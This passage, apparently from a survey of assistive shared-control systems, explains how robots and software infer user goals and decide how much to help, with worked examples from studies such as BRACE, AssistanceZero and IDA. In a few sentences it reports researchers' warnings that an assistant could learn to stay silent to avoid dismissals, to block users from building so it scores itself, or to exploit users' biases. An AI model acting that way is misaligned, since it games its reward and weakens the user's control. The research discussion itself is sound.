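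Copies of one model can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. In Fu and colleagues' study, CASPER often guessed wrong, and users complained that it kept interrupting them. That study used a different language model and tasks, and each team found its own method better, so the two results don't settle which design is best. Asking the user prevents the deadlock at the drawer, because a wrong guess leads only to a key press and some irritation. Weak continuous help avoids the interruptions but leaves more of the work to the user.

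CASPER guesses only the current step, but a user who picks up an apple may want to put it on a plate or hand it to someone. The model in *I See What You Want* therefore predicts both the current action and the "mission" it serves, in free text, from four moments of video and a list of completed actions. Its training data came from 5,500 recorded robot episodes.

The predicted missions had an average similarity of 0.82 to the reference descriptions, measured as cosine similarity between sentence embeddings, where 1 is the maximum. The best general model without this training reached 0.56. The new model's mission score fell to 0.72 when the descriptions of both the action and the mission were absent from the training data. These scores aren't accuracy rates, since "put the apple on the plate" and "put the apple in the basket" are similar sentences that require different movements.

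The mission score was already 0.78 at the start of an action and rose only to 0.85 near its end. Most of the score therefore came from the scene and the completed actions, and relatively little from the current movement. That works well for someone who does the usual thing with an apple, but a user who wants something unusual has to rely on the final check, in which the operator approves the mission before the robot takes over. This check is more important because the model has no calibrated confidence. In five real tasks with five trials each, operators spent 35% less time steering with this model than when GPT-4o predicted the mission, and 40% less than with GPT-5.6 Luna.

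### What spoken instructions settle

An instruction such as "put the pen in the red cup" gives the object, the action and the destination, which are most of what these systems otherwise have to guess. It can also specify a goal that no model would have proposed. *Assistron* starts from such instructions. A vision-language-action model makes the large movements, and the user takes over with a joystick when a camera-based detector predicts contact and the model is about to open or close the gripper. The user can also intervene at any other time.

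Seventeen novices used it to rearrange a table to match a photograph. This took five subtasks, such as opening a drawer and putting a pen in a cup. The novices chose their own words and had seven minutes.

| Control | Subtasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Voice only | 13.7% | Ran out of time |
| Voice and joystick (*Assistron*) | 91.3% | 324.5 seconds |
| Joystick only | 96.3% | 305.9 seconds |

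Most voice-only failures came from imprecise movement, not from misunderstanding the words. An instruction doesn't specify the grip angle or when to let go, and the model often got these wrong. With *Assistron*, people steered for 42% of the time and spoke for 15%, so they were active for about 183 seconds in total. They reported less mental and physical effort than with the joystick alone, but trusted the system less.

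Once the user has named the red cup, a leftward push on the joystick is better evidence about where the pen should be above the cup than about which cup the user wants. An assistant can treat the instruction as a strong prior over goals and the joystick input as evidence about the details. If there are two cups and the user says only "Put it in the cup," the assistant still has to infer both which cup the user wants and where the pen should be above it.

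An instruction can also go out of date or have no effect. In one *Assistron* trial, the user opened a drawer and then asked the robot to put a grape in it, but the robot stayed at the drawer until the user steered it away. If a user asks for the red cup and then steers steadily towards the blue one, the assistant has to infer whether the user misspoke, changed their mind or is avoiding an obstacle. Methods for detecting a missing goal are therefore still useful after the user has stated a goal.

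### Inferring intent from screen activity

Software that watches a computer screen faces an even more open-ended problem, because people use computers for almost anything. In *Small Models, Big Results*, Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025) infer a user's intent from a series of screenshots and clicks. Their method summarises each step, discards any speculation about the user's purpose, and then has a second model describe the overall intent.

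The evaluation breaks the predicted and reference descriptions into single facts, such as "the flight is on Friday", and computes an F1 score, which combines the share of predicted facts that are correct with the share of reference facts that were found. A small model from 2024 scored 0.752 on websites and 0.630 on Android apps. Part of the gap came from poor reference descriptions. On 100 Android examples, the score rose from 0.596 to 0.701 when experts wrote the references.

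People don't fully agree about these intents either. In earlier work that Cohen and colleagues cite, descriptions written by different people matched for only 80% of web tasks and 76% of phone tasks. A more capable model would face the same limits, because recorded actions don't always reveal the intent behind them. The clicks are the same whether someone chose a flight for its price or its departure time. Another user set out to delete all emails from one sender but found none, so the recording didn't show that the user had wanted to delete anything.

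These tests also gave the model the whole recording of a single task, whereas an assistant has to guess the user's goal partway through. Recordings of ordinary use are also messier, and *FC-MIR* (2025) notes that they contain many redundant or ineffective inputs.

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds a longer-term picture of the user. It turns emails or screenshots into statements such as "is preparing for a friend's wedding", gives each one a confidence level, and revises it as new evidence arrives. In a test with 18 people, who each supplied 200 emails, participants judged 76% of the sampled statements correct. In a five-day trial with screenshots from five people, the figure was 79%.

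The confidence values were less impressive. Shaikh and colleagues measured them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the truth (1 if the statement was true, 0 if false), so lower is better. The system scored 0.17 on emails and 0.28 on screens. Giving every screen statement a confidence of 79% would have scored about 0.17, so the system's values were worse than a constant. Most of the error came from underconfidence, which is safer than overconfidence, but an assistant that waits for high confidence would miss many good opportunities to help.

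Content on a user's screen may also be unrelated to what the user wants. The system treated a phishing email on one participant's screen as a sign of that person's interests. Participants flagged 7 of 180 statements as violating their privacy, even though a filter was supposed to remove such material.

A harder test is to predict what the user will do next. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, trained a model called LongNAP on a month of phone use by 20 people, about 360,000 actions. The training needs no manual labels, because each prediction can be checked against what the user did next. Another model rated how similar each predicted sequence was to the actual one, and 17.1% of predictions scored at least 0.5 out of 1. Among LongNAP's most confident predictions, 26% did.

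Predicting a person's actions more accurately wouldn't necessarily help the model assist them. One of the paper's examples is a person who keeps snoozing the alarm. The model might predict another snooze, but the person may still want to get up, just as the walker who ate a doughnut may have wanted to reach the café.

*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that infers the user's immediate goal and learns when help is welcome. Coco treats accepted suggestions as successes and dismissed ones as mistakes. This feedback alone could teach it to stay silent, since suggestions it never makes can't be dismissed. Coco therefore also looks back for moments when the user got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help, and counts its earlier silence as a mistake. Over a week with ten users, its F1 score for deciding when to help rose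 from 0.199 to 0.515. That score measures the timing of the offers, so it could rise without the inferred goals becoming more accurate.

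## Helping while the goal is still uncertain

An assistant may know the possible goals and their probabilities, but it still has to decide how to move. Suppose a robot arm is some distance from cups A and B, and the assistant gives each cup a 0.5 probability of being the user's goal. The assistant can wait for more evidence, start helping the user reach one cup, or look for a movement that suits both.

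### Three rules for the next movement

Under *predict-then-act*, the assistant waits until one goal's probability passes a threshold, then helps with that goal alone. Until then the user has full control but no help.

*Blending* mixes the user's command with the assistant's:

executed command = (1 − α) × the user's command + α × the assistant's command

If the user pushes straight forward and the best movement towards A is 0.6 to the left and 0.8 forward, an α of 0.5 moves the arm 0.3 to the left and 0.9 forward. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) call the choice of α *arbitration*. Their user study indicated that α should depend on the assistant's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is. Their *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* shows that many older methods are versions of blending. For example, predict-then-act is blending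 in which α jumps from zero at the threshold.

Blending usually mixes the user's command with the assistant's best command for the most probable goal, so it ignores the other goals. Mixing two good commands can also produce a bad one. If the user steers left of a vase and the assistant steers right, an equal mix hits the vase.

Under the third rule, the assistant minimises the *expected cost*. It averages each movement's cost-to-go over all the goals, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the movement with the lowest average. In this invented example, moving towards A also starts turning the hand to grasp it.

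| Movement | Cost left if the goal is A | Cost left if the goal is B | Average if A has probability 0.5 | Average at 0.7 | Average at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Towards A | 3.5 | 6 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Wait | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If *p* is the probability of A, moving towards A leaves an average cost of 3.5*p* + 6(1 − *p*), or 6 − 2.5*p*. Moving forward leaves a cost of 4, so it is the best move until *p* exceeds 0.8. When *p* is 0.7, a predict-then-act assistant with a threshold of 0.9 would wait, leaving a cost of 5. With a threshold of 0.6, it would move towards A too early, leaving an average cost of 4.25.

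### Planning for a hidden goal

In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) derive the expected-cost rule from a partially observable Markov decision process, in which part of the state is hidden. The state consists of the arm's position *x*, which the assistant knows, and the user's goal *g*, about which it has only a belief *b*.

In the exact solution, the assistant picks the action *a* with the lowest

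Q(b, x, a) = (the sum of b(g) × C(x, g, a) over all goals) + the expected V(b′, x′)

Q here measures cost, so lower is better. C is the immediate cost, x′ is the arm's next position and b′ is the belief after the user's next input. V is the lowest Q available from x′ and b′. Computing V means planning for every belief the next input could produce, then for every belief that could follow each of those, and so on, which is too slow to do fifty times a second for a real arm.

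*Hindsight optimisation* replaces V(b′, x′) with something much easier to compute. For each goal, the assistant works out V_g(x′), the cost-to-go if it knew that goal for certain, and averages these figures using its present belief. The two sums then combine:

Q(b, x, a) ≈ the sum of b(g) × [C(x, g, a) + V_g(x′)] = the sum of b(g) × Q_g(x, a)

This is the rule in the table. It is optimistic because it assumes the best continuation for each goal, as if the assistant would learn the goal right after the next movement.

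The same optimism explains why the assistant never acts to gather information. Suppose it could spend one step asking the user which cup to fetch. The arm would stay where it is, so asking would score 5, the same as waiting and worse than moving forward. The answer wouldn't improve the score because the calculation already assumes that the assistant will know the goal by the next step.

Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because users steer continuously and so provide evidence anyway. They also expect frequent questions to frustrate users, and point out that their assistant will never push against users just to see how they react. The approximation is less suitable for a user who lets go of the joystick and waits for the arm to choose.

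In their experiments, the assistant's cost included the squared difference between the executed movement and the user's command. It also calculated each V_g as if the robot would finish the task alone, which avoids relying on the user model a second time. If the average cost-to-go is roughly a straight slope near the arm, the best movement is

executed movement = the user's command − ½ × the slope of the average cost-to-go

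Each cup in effect pulls on the arm in proportion to its probability. Suppose cup A is ahead and to the left, with a pull of 0.6 left and 0.8 forward, and cup B mirrors it on the right. When the cups are equally probable, the sideways pulls cancel and the average pull is 0.8 forward. When A's probability rises to 0.75, the average pull becomes 0.3 left and 0.8 forward.

When the arm is directly between the cups, no movement helps with both. The pulls toward the two cups cancel completely when the cups are equally probable, and the help grows linearly as one becomes more probable, much as in blending. If the user lets go while the pulls cancel, the arm can stay there indefinitely.

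### Faster help that users liked less

Javdani and colleagues compared the expected-cost rule with blending in a grasping study. Ten people, all with experience in robotics, used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup with a robot arm. Each person grasped each object once with each method. Both methods predicted the goal in the same way, but blending set its share of control to

α = 1 − (distance to the nearest target ÷ D), or 0 if that is negative

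where D is a fixed distance. Blending therefore gave no help at the start of the reach, while the expected-cost method helped from the first moment.

People finished significantly faster and used significantly less joystick input with the expected-cost method than with blending, but they felt less in control. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer expected cost), the average answer was 2.9. With ten people, this preference for blending was not statistically significant. One participant recognised that the expected-cost method was faster but disliked the feeling that "it has a mind of its own".

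The recordings help explain the split. One person who preferred the expected-cost method let the robot do most of the moving and corrected it only to indicate which object they wanted. They never pushed in the direction that led towards all three objects, because the arm went that way by itself. People who preferred blending often pushed against the expected-cost assistant. For one of them, the assistant would have pushed the same way even if it had been given the goal, so the problem was the route and not the prediction. The simple distance-based cost function evidently didn't describe how that person wanted to reach the object.

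The feeding study in the 2017 paper by Javdani, Admoni and colleagues recruited 23 people to guide a robot arm to a bite of food on a plate. This time, users ranked the expected-cost method above blending. For 69% of the time, the predictor could not confidently identify which bite the user wanted, so an assistant that needed a confident prediction could give little help during those periods.

The difficulty of the controls probably explains much of the difference. In the grasping study, two joysticks controlled all three directions of the hand's movement, so people could easily reach towards an object without help. Blending let them do that, then helped near the end. The feeding joystick had three modes and was laborious to use without help, and the bites were too hard to tell apart for blending to help early. People may be more willing to give up control when keeping it takes a lot of work.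 The two studies also differed in their tasks and participants, so a direct test would give the same people an easy and a difficult controller for the same task.

### Learning how much to help

A designer can also let the assistant learn α, its share of control, from experience. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, January 2026) presents BRACE, a blending assistant that sets α from the current position, nearby obstacles and its whole belief about the user's goal. BRACE's inference and assistance are trained together.

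Under certain conditions, the assistant's best share of control provably falls as uncertainty about the goal rises, and grows as obstacles make errors more serious. This doesn't contradict the expected-cost rule, under which an assistant can help fully when a goal has a probability of only 0.5, because one condition of the proof is that extra help is worth more for the true goal than for the average goal. When moving forward suits both cups equally, extra help is worth the same for each, so the condition fails and uncertainty is no reason to hold back.

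Farhadi and colleagues fitted a noisy-rational user model to 1,968 cursor movements with known goals. The model identified the right goal 74.6% of the time a quarter of the way along the path, and 91.2% of the time halfway. They then used reinforcement learning to set the share of control. They also used the reward to adjust the belief about the user's goal, because a belief can be accurate on average yet wrong when errors matter most, such as in a narrow passage.

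Twelve people used a game controller to steer a cursor past obstacles to a target. The assistants compared included one by Reddy and colleagues that learns without explicitly estimating the user's goal, and IDA, which overrides the user only when an expert program's action seems better.

| Control | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 72.1% | 8.44 seconds |
| User sets the share of control | 86.8% | 4.50 seconds |
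| Reddy and colleagues' assistant | 89.8% | 5.62 seconds |
| IDA | 92.5% | 5.07 seconds |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 seconds |

BRACE's share of control averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clearer. Users also rated it highly, but Farhadi and colleagues attribute much of their satisfaction to an on-screen display that showed which goal the assistant had inferred and how much it was helping.

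Their evidence for training the two parts together is that the system succeeded 81.5% of the time when the fitted belief stayed frozen and 94.9% when the reward could adjust it after the initial fitting. Skipping that fitting and learning everything from the reward gave 90.7%. However, the frozen belief may have been a weak baseline. It took 4.13 seconds per attempt, while a version that treated all goals as equally likely throughout took 3.96, so if both tests used the same task, the frozen belief was no better than having none.

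BRACE needs an expert program that can already reach every goal, although the program can be imperfect. With an expert that succeeded only 63.1% of the time, BRACE succeeded 90.5% of the time. The tests with robot arms used simulated users, and the cursor study did not include the expected-cost rule, so it is unclear whether people would do better with BRACE or with the expected-cost rule.

### Asking when the answer would change the movement

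The table of costs also shows how much the assistant can gain by asking the user for the goal. When the goals are equally probable, the assistant's best movement is forward, which leaves a cost of 4. If it knew which cup the user wanted, it would move towards that cup and leave a cost of 3.5. An immediate answer therefore lowers the cost by at most 0.5, and an assistant should ask only if the interruption adds less than that.

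Now suppose something blocks the way forward. If the cups are equally probable, the best remaining option is to guess one, which leaves 4.75 points on average, so an answer is worth 1.25 points. When A's probability is 0.9, an answer is worth only 0.25 points, whether or not the way forward is blocked. The right time to ask is therefore when the probable goals require different movements, which may be much later than when uncertainty is greatest.

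These figures assume that the user's next input will reveal the goal anyway. A question is worth more if the user has let go of the joystick or if the inputs for both cups will look the same for a long time, and less if the user may misunderstand it.

### Advice the user can refuse

An assistant can also suggest an action and let the user decide. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, by De Peuter and Kaski, studies an assistant that doesn't know the user's reward function or biases. It offers advice of the form "have you considered doing this?" and learns from what the user does next.

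In this user model, the user first makes a noisy-rational choice without the advice, then chooses between that action and the suggestion. The second choice has a separate rationality parameter, β₂, because it is easier. It depends on how much better the suggestion seems *to the user*. With β₂ = 1, a user adopts a suggestion that seems two points better 88% of the time and one that seems two points worse 12% of the time. A refusal can therefore mean that the assistant has misjudged the reward or that a bias makes good advice look bad.

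The assistant plans by simulating many possible futures. In each one, it draws a reward function and a set of biases from its current beliefs about the user, then predicts how a user with those traits would respond to its advice. Unlike hindsight optimisation, this method accounts for what the assistant can learn from the response. If some kinds of user would accept a suggestion and others would refuse it, the user's choice helps the assistant infer which kind it is advising.

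De Peuter and Kaski tested this on simulated users planning a day trip from 100 possible places. About half the users had an anchoring bias and refused to consider any place more than 500 metres from their current route. Advice produced significantly better trips than all the alternatives once users had made 18 or more choices. One alternative asked users to compare pairs of trips, inferred their preferences and planned the trip itself. A hybrid that could advise and also change the plan directly was ahead after eight choices.

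The assistants that gave advice did better mainly because users ignored their bad suggestions, so their mistakes did less damage. They inferred users' preferences only slightly more accurately than the other assistants. The simulated users were bound to reject most bad suggestions, since the model makes them compare each one with their own choice. Real people may accept bad advice because they trust the machine or are tired.

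In the second test, users managed the stock of a shop over 50 rounds. They earned 123.7 points on average without help and 185.5 with advice, nearly as many as the 187.6 earned by a program that knew their true reward function. Automating after watching the user for ten rounds earned 165.6. But when users could make only a few decisions themselves, it was better to automate from the start, since advice still leaves the user to make every decision.

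This approach is limited in shared control because the user has to consider each suggestion. Nobody can do that fifty times a second, but a user could accept or refuse a suggestion about which grip to use. The assistant also needs a good model of the user's biases, and De Peuter and Kaski warn that the assistant could use such a model to exploit those biases and weaken the user's control.

### Users who know they are being helped

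The expected-cost rule treats users as if they acted alone. In an *assistance game*, the user and the assistant are two players who share a reward function, but only the user knows that function. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues define the game by its states, each player's actions, the transition probabilities, the set of possible reward functions, the players' initial beliefs and the discount factor. Both players receive the user's true reward, so the user has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn.

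In one example, a person wants paperclips and staples, and values a paperclip at *w* and a staple at 1 − *w*. The person can make two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose a paperclip is worth *w* = 0.52 points to a person and a staple is worth 0.48. Someone acting alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 points. A robot that initially considered every *w* from 0 to 1 equally likely would then estimate *w* at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 points to this person, for a total of 47.84. If the person instead makes one paperclip and one staple, worth 1 point, the robot can infer a nearly equal preference and make 50 of each. The total is then 51, over 3 points higher, although the person's own two items are worth 0.04 points less.

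An observer who assumes that people act as efficiently as they would alone would misread a user who is trying to teach. In shared control, for example, a user might push further left than necessary to show which cup they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that demonstrating a task as one would do it alone is not, in general, part of the best joint strategy, and they advise designers to expect users to depart from such demonstrations.

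They also prove that a single-agent planning problem with a hidden reward can represent the game, and that the best joint strategy needs only the current state and the assistant's belief. Solving that problem is still hard because each action includes a rule for what the user would do under every possible reward. With three user actions and ten possible rewards, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the user already knows the reward. Its method also works without assuming a rational user. The method made it possible to solve larger games, in which the user taught and the assistant interpreted the user's actions as teaching.

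The best joint strategy depends on both players having agreed on how to interpret each other, but real users and machines have no such agreement. If the robot in the example took the choice of one paperclip and one staple for a mistake, it wouldn't learn what the user was trying to teach it.

### A building assistant with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

Earlier assistance games had about ten possible rewards. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible rewards. The user sees the plan of a house, but the assistant doesn't. Both can place and break blocks in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. They share a score, which rises by one point for each correct change and falls by one for each incorrect change. As with the two cups, some help suits many goals. The assistant can dig the foundation knowing little about the house, but it needs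 to know a lot to add the final decorations.

Standard reinforcement learning mostly failed because an assistant that doesn't know the plan tends to place wrong blocks at first, so it learned to do almost nothing. The best version built only 7% of the house. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could teach it to stop users from placing blocks so it could place them itself.

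Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the user will do next. A search program then simulates possible sequences of actions by the user and the assistant, using those predictions to estimate the reward, and picks the assistant's next action. With the same simulated user, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the user's place and break actions from 200 to 158.

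BRACE's results seem to favour the opposite approach, since it did better when the reward could change the belief. But learning both prediction and action from the reward alone was hard in both projects. AssistanceZero trains its predictions on the true house plans, and BRACE worked best when it began with a belief fitted to known goals. A designer who has data on known goals should probably train on it first, then use the reward to refine the belief.

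The assistant also needs a model of how users build. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 sessions, half of which included a human helper, and compared several models with the recordings. The prediction error in the table is the average of −log P(the person's actual action) when people built alone, so lower is better.

| User model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
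|---|---|---|
| Approximately noisy-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Trained to build as well as possible | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates the recordings and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The noisy-rational model predicted people's actions least accurately and built much faster than they did. A lower β might have narrowed the gap, but assistants trained with the two reward-based models also performed worst when paired with other simulated users. The model that combined imitation with planning produced the best assistants, so Laidlaw and colleagues used it for the final version. This user model reflects any adjustments people made for the human helper, but it stays fixed during training. Unlike the user in the paperclip example, it does not learn to teach the assistant.

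In the final test, 16 people each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in varying orders. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

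Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high, and when the user broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. It could infer the height of the whole wall from that correction because it had learned how houses are usually built. A user with an unusual design would have to correct more blocks one by one.

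## Helping without a model of the user

Assistants that act under uncertainty still need a lot of advance knowledge. An expected-cost assistant needs a cost-to-go for every goal, and AssistanceZero trained on house plans and a model of how people build. Sometimes a designer has none of this knowledge. The machine may move in ways nobody has modelled, the goals may be impossible to list, and the designer may not trust any model of the user's errors. But someone can usually tell whether an attempt succeeded. In their 2018 drone study, Reddy and colleagues used such judgments to train an assistant that never infers a goal explicitly.

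### Learning from commands and verdicts

The method was developed on Lunar Lander, with the flags in a new place on every attempt. The assistant receives eight numbers describing the craft's position, speed, tilt, rate of turn and contact with the ground, but not the position of the flags. A neural network takes these numbers, treats the player's latest command as one more sensor reading, and estimates Q for each of six commands, which combine steering left, right or not at all with the main engine on or off.

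As with the drone, the reward combines a known part with a verdict at the end. In the game, the known part penalises speed and tilt, which are dangerous wherever the player wants to land. The verdict is a large reward for landing between the flags or a large penalty for crashing or leaving the screen. After each attempt, the training program moves every Q closer to

reward for this step + γ × the highest Q at the next step

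so the final verdict gradually affects the values of earlier actions. When a player has been pressing left, attempts that end further left succeed more often. The network therefore learns to give leftward movement a higher Q when the command is "left".

The network learns the player's habits as part of its environment. Training can in principle compensate for slow reactions, slips and false beliefs about the physics without telling them apart. But no part of the network has to represent where the player wants to land. An explicit belief of 0.998 in the wrong goal shows a builder what has gone wrong. With this assistant, the builder can only change the command, keep everything else fixed, and see how the Q values change. The assistant also has no inferred goal to display to the user, whereas BRACE displayed one.

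### Which commands the assistant accepts

An assistant that always took the action with the highest Q would often ignore the player. People steer by watching what their commands do, so their commands would then become less informative. Reddy and colleagues' assistant instead takes the acceptable action closest to the player's. An action is acceptable if

Q(action) − Q(worst) ≥ (1 − α) × (Q(best) − Q(worst))

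where the tolerance α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the best action is acceptable, and at 1 every action is. In this invented example, the player steers left with the engine off while the craft is falling too fast.

| Command | Q | Q above the worst | Parts that match the player's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, engine on | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| Left, engine on | −12 | 8 | 1 |
| Right, engine on | −14 | 6 | 0 |
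| No steering, engine off | −17 | 3 | 1 |
| Left, engine off (the player's command) | −18 | 2 | 2 |
| Right, engine off | −20 | 0 | 1 |

With α = 0.6, an action must score at least 4 in the third column. The player's command scores lower, so the assistant takes the closest acceptable action, "left, engine on", which keeps the player's steering but fires the engine. With α = 0.1, the threshold is 9 and the assistant drops the steering too. With α = 0.9, the threshold is 1 and the assistant carries out the player's command unchanged.

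Unlike β, α does not depend on the units of Q. But the rule compares each action with the worst one, so it can be too lenient when the worst action is very bad. If "right, engine off" led to certain disaster and had a Q of −60, the player's command would score 42 against a threshold of 20. The assistant would accept the command, although it is no better than before.

### Simulated pilots

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on three simulated pilots. The slow pilot repeated its last action with probability 0.85 at each step, and the noisy pilot took a wrong action 30% of the time. The signalling pilot ignored gravity and fired only the side thrusters to move towards the flags.

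| Pilot | Success alone | Success with help | Crashes alone | Crashes with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 15% | 29% | 75% | 19% |
| Noisy | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |
| Signalling | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |

The assistant succeeded in only 3% of attempts without a pilot, so the pilot's commands did give it useful information. But it was much better at preventing crashes than at reaching the flags. Keeping the craft upright doesn't require knowing the player's goal. The share of the slow pilot's attempts that ended in neither a success nor a crash rose from 10% without help to about 53% with it. A pilot trained to play well with the flags visible succeeded in 72% of attempts.

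Another test paired each pilot with assistants trained on other pilots. The slow pilot succeeded 31% of the time with an assistant trained on slow pilots, 38% with one trained on noisy pilots and 29% with one trained on no pilot. Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The signalling pilot, however, succeeded 46% of the time with its own assistant and never with the slow pilot's. Reddy and colleagues had adjusted the reward to suit this pilot in a related experiment, which may explain why 46% is so much higher than the 6% in the table. Training the assistant on its own pilot therefore mattered when the pilot used the controls in an unusual way, while the other two pilots mostly needed the same general help.

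Explicit inference still worked better when the builder had the knowledge it needs. For the slow pilot, Reddy and colleagues replaced the raw command with a goal inferred by Bayes' rule, using a noisy-rational model. This helped much more, because the slow pilot behaved enough like a good one for the inference to be accurate. A network trained to predict the goal from recorded commands also worked better than the raw command.

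### People in the game and with the drone

Twelve people then played 30 attempts with help and 30 without, after 20 practice attempts. The researchers had trained the assistant without a pilot and continued training it on each person's play, with α set to 0.6. Every participant landed between the flags significantly more often with help and crashed significantly less. With help, participants also succeeded more often than the assistant alone, but they crashed more often than it did. They liked the protection from crashes but found the assistant somewhat inconsistent and thought it focused too much on steadying the craft at the expense of landing it.

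Four people flew the drone, 20 times with help and 20 without. They rarely reached the landing pad without help but reached it consistently with help, a significant improvement.

The drone result is weaker evidence for implicit inference than it seems. The researchers set α to 1 while the pilot was pressing a key and to 0 otherwise, so under the rule above, the pilot's commands went through unchanged and the assistant flew only when the pilot let go. The recordings fit this, since pilots first turned the camera towards the object and then left the flying to the assistant. This division of labour is sensible, but it doesn't require the assistant to work out which object the pilot wants.

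### The price of feedback

A verdict at the end of an attempt carries little information, so training takes many attempts. The assistants for the simulated pilots needed between 236 and 800. At up to 20 seconds each, 800 attempts could take more than four hours, so Reddy and colleagues did most of the training before a person took part. The verdicts were also unusually reliable, because the game produced them automatically and, in the drone study, an experimenter who knew the target pressed the button. A user at home might forget to answer, or reject a good landing because the flight was unpleasant.

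An assistant can need less feedback if it learns only what helps with any goal. In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, Schaff and Walter (2020) trained an assistant to give only this general help by adding a correction to the user's command. People playing Lunar Lander succeeded more and crashed less with it, and all of them preferred it to a placebo. It also helped when the goal was to fly to a floating target instead of landing.

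Another way is to reward the interface for responding predictably. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) describes two such interfaces that Reddy helped to develop, ASHA and First Contact. Their objectives favour interfaces where the user's inputs strongly affect what happens next, as measured by mutual information, which is high when different inputs reliably lead to different results. Mutual information doesn't measure whether the user wanted those results. An interface that always swaps left and right scores as well as one that never does, so the user may have to adapt to the interface. Myers and colleagues also point out that ASHA and First Contact look only one step ahead.

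### Steering commands towards skilled behaviour

An assistant can also learn from recordings of skilled operators. Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, use a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove random noise. In training, it learns to recover skilled actions from noisy versions of them. In use, the assistant adds noise to the user's command and lets the model clean it up as if it had been a skilled action:

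noisy command = √m × the user's command + √(1 − m) × random noise

The noise has a variance of 1, and *m* sets how much of the user's command remains after the noise is added. The forward diffusion ratio determines *m* by setting how many of the noise-adding steps the assistant applies. The result stays close to what the user asked for when there is little noise, and resembles what a skilled operator would typically do when there is a lot.

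Suppose skilled operators' steering at some point in a task averages 0, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the user pushes fully left, which counts as 1. With an ideal model, the executed action averages 0.80 if *m* is 0.99, 0.26 if *m* is 0.9, and only 0.04 if *m* is 0.5. This correction helps a user whose hand slipped, but it also pulls a user who wants something unusual back towards ordinary behaviour. *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* (2024) states that the ratio formally bounds how far the executed action can depart from the user's. The builder still has to choose the ratio, and one setting may not suit a whole task.

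*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets the diffusion assistant override the user only when its action has a higher expected return (Q) than the user's for every possible goal. In the game Lunar Lander, for example, firing the main engine while the craft is tipping over is bad wherever the player wants to land. Eight people played the game with no help, constant help and this selective help, without being told which they were using.

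| Control | Landed at the goal | Crashed | Ran out of time | Landed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Constant help | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| Selective help (IDA) | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Constant help prevented the most crashes, but in 28% of attempts with it, the craft stayed intact without achieving the player's goal. People also found selective help easier to use and felt more in control with it. The difference was larger in a simulated task where a robot arm had to touch targets that could appear anywhere. A noisy pilot hit 1.6 targets a minute alone, 3.3 with selective help and none with constant help, perhaps because the diffusion model could not infer the target's exact position from the pilot's commands.

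Selective help needs no model of the user, but it does need a program that can score actions for every goal. McMahan and colleagues trained theirs in simulation for up to three million steps. When they replaced the real list of goals in the arm task with randomly sampled nearby positions, pilots with the assistant still did roughly as well as they did alone, or better. The rule is also deliberately cautious. If the assistant's action is better for only eight of nine landing sites, the assistant does nothing, even when the player is obviously not heading for the ninth. McMahan and colleagues suggest removing unlikely goals from the comparison, but that would again require a belief about what the user wants.

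Newer versions mostly aim to run faster and follow the user's input more closely. In *FlashBack*, Sun, Ji and colleagues (2025) replace the many noise-removing steps with a faster kind of generative model. They warn that earlier diffusion assistants may ignore the user's input. Fu and colleagues list systems from 2026, including DiSCo, which uses diffusion, and one based on flow models, another method for turning noise into skilled actions. They argue that all of these may struggle with tasks outside their training data.

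Their own user study illustrates the problem with *SAPS*, which blends in a pretrained robot policy without inferring intent. Eight of the twelve participants ranked it last, and some said it "often resisted their inputs", although they had told it the goal aloud. A policy that has been given the goal can still steer the robot toward it in its usual way, against the user's inputs.

### Keeping the user's options open

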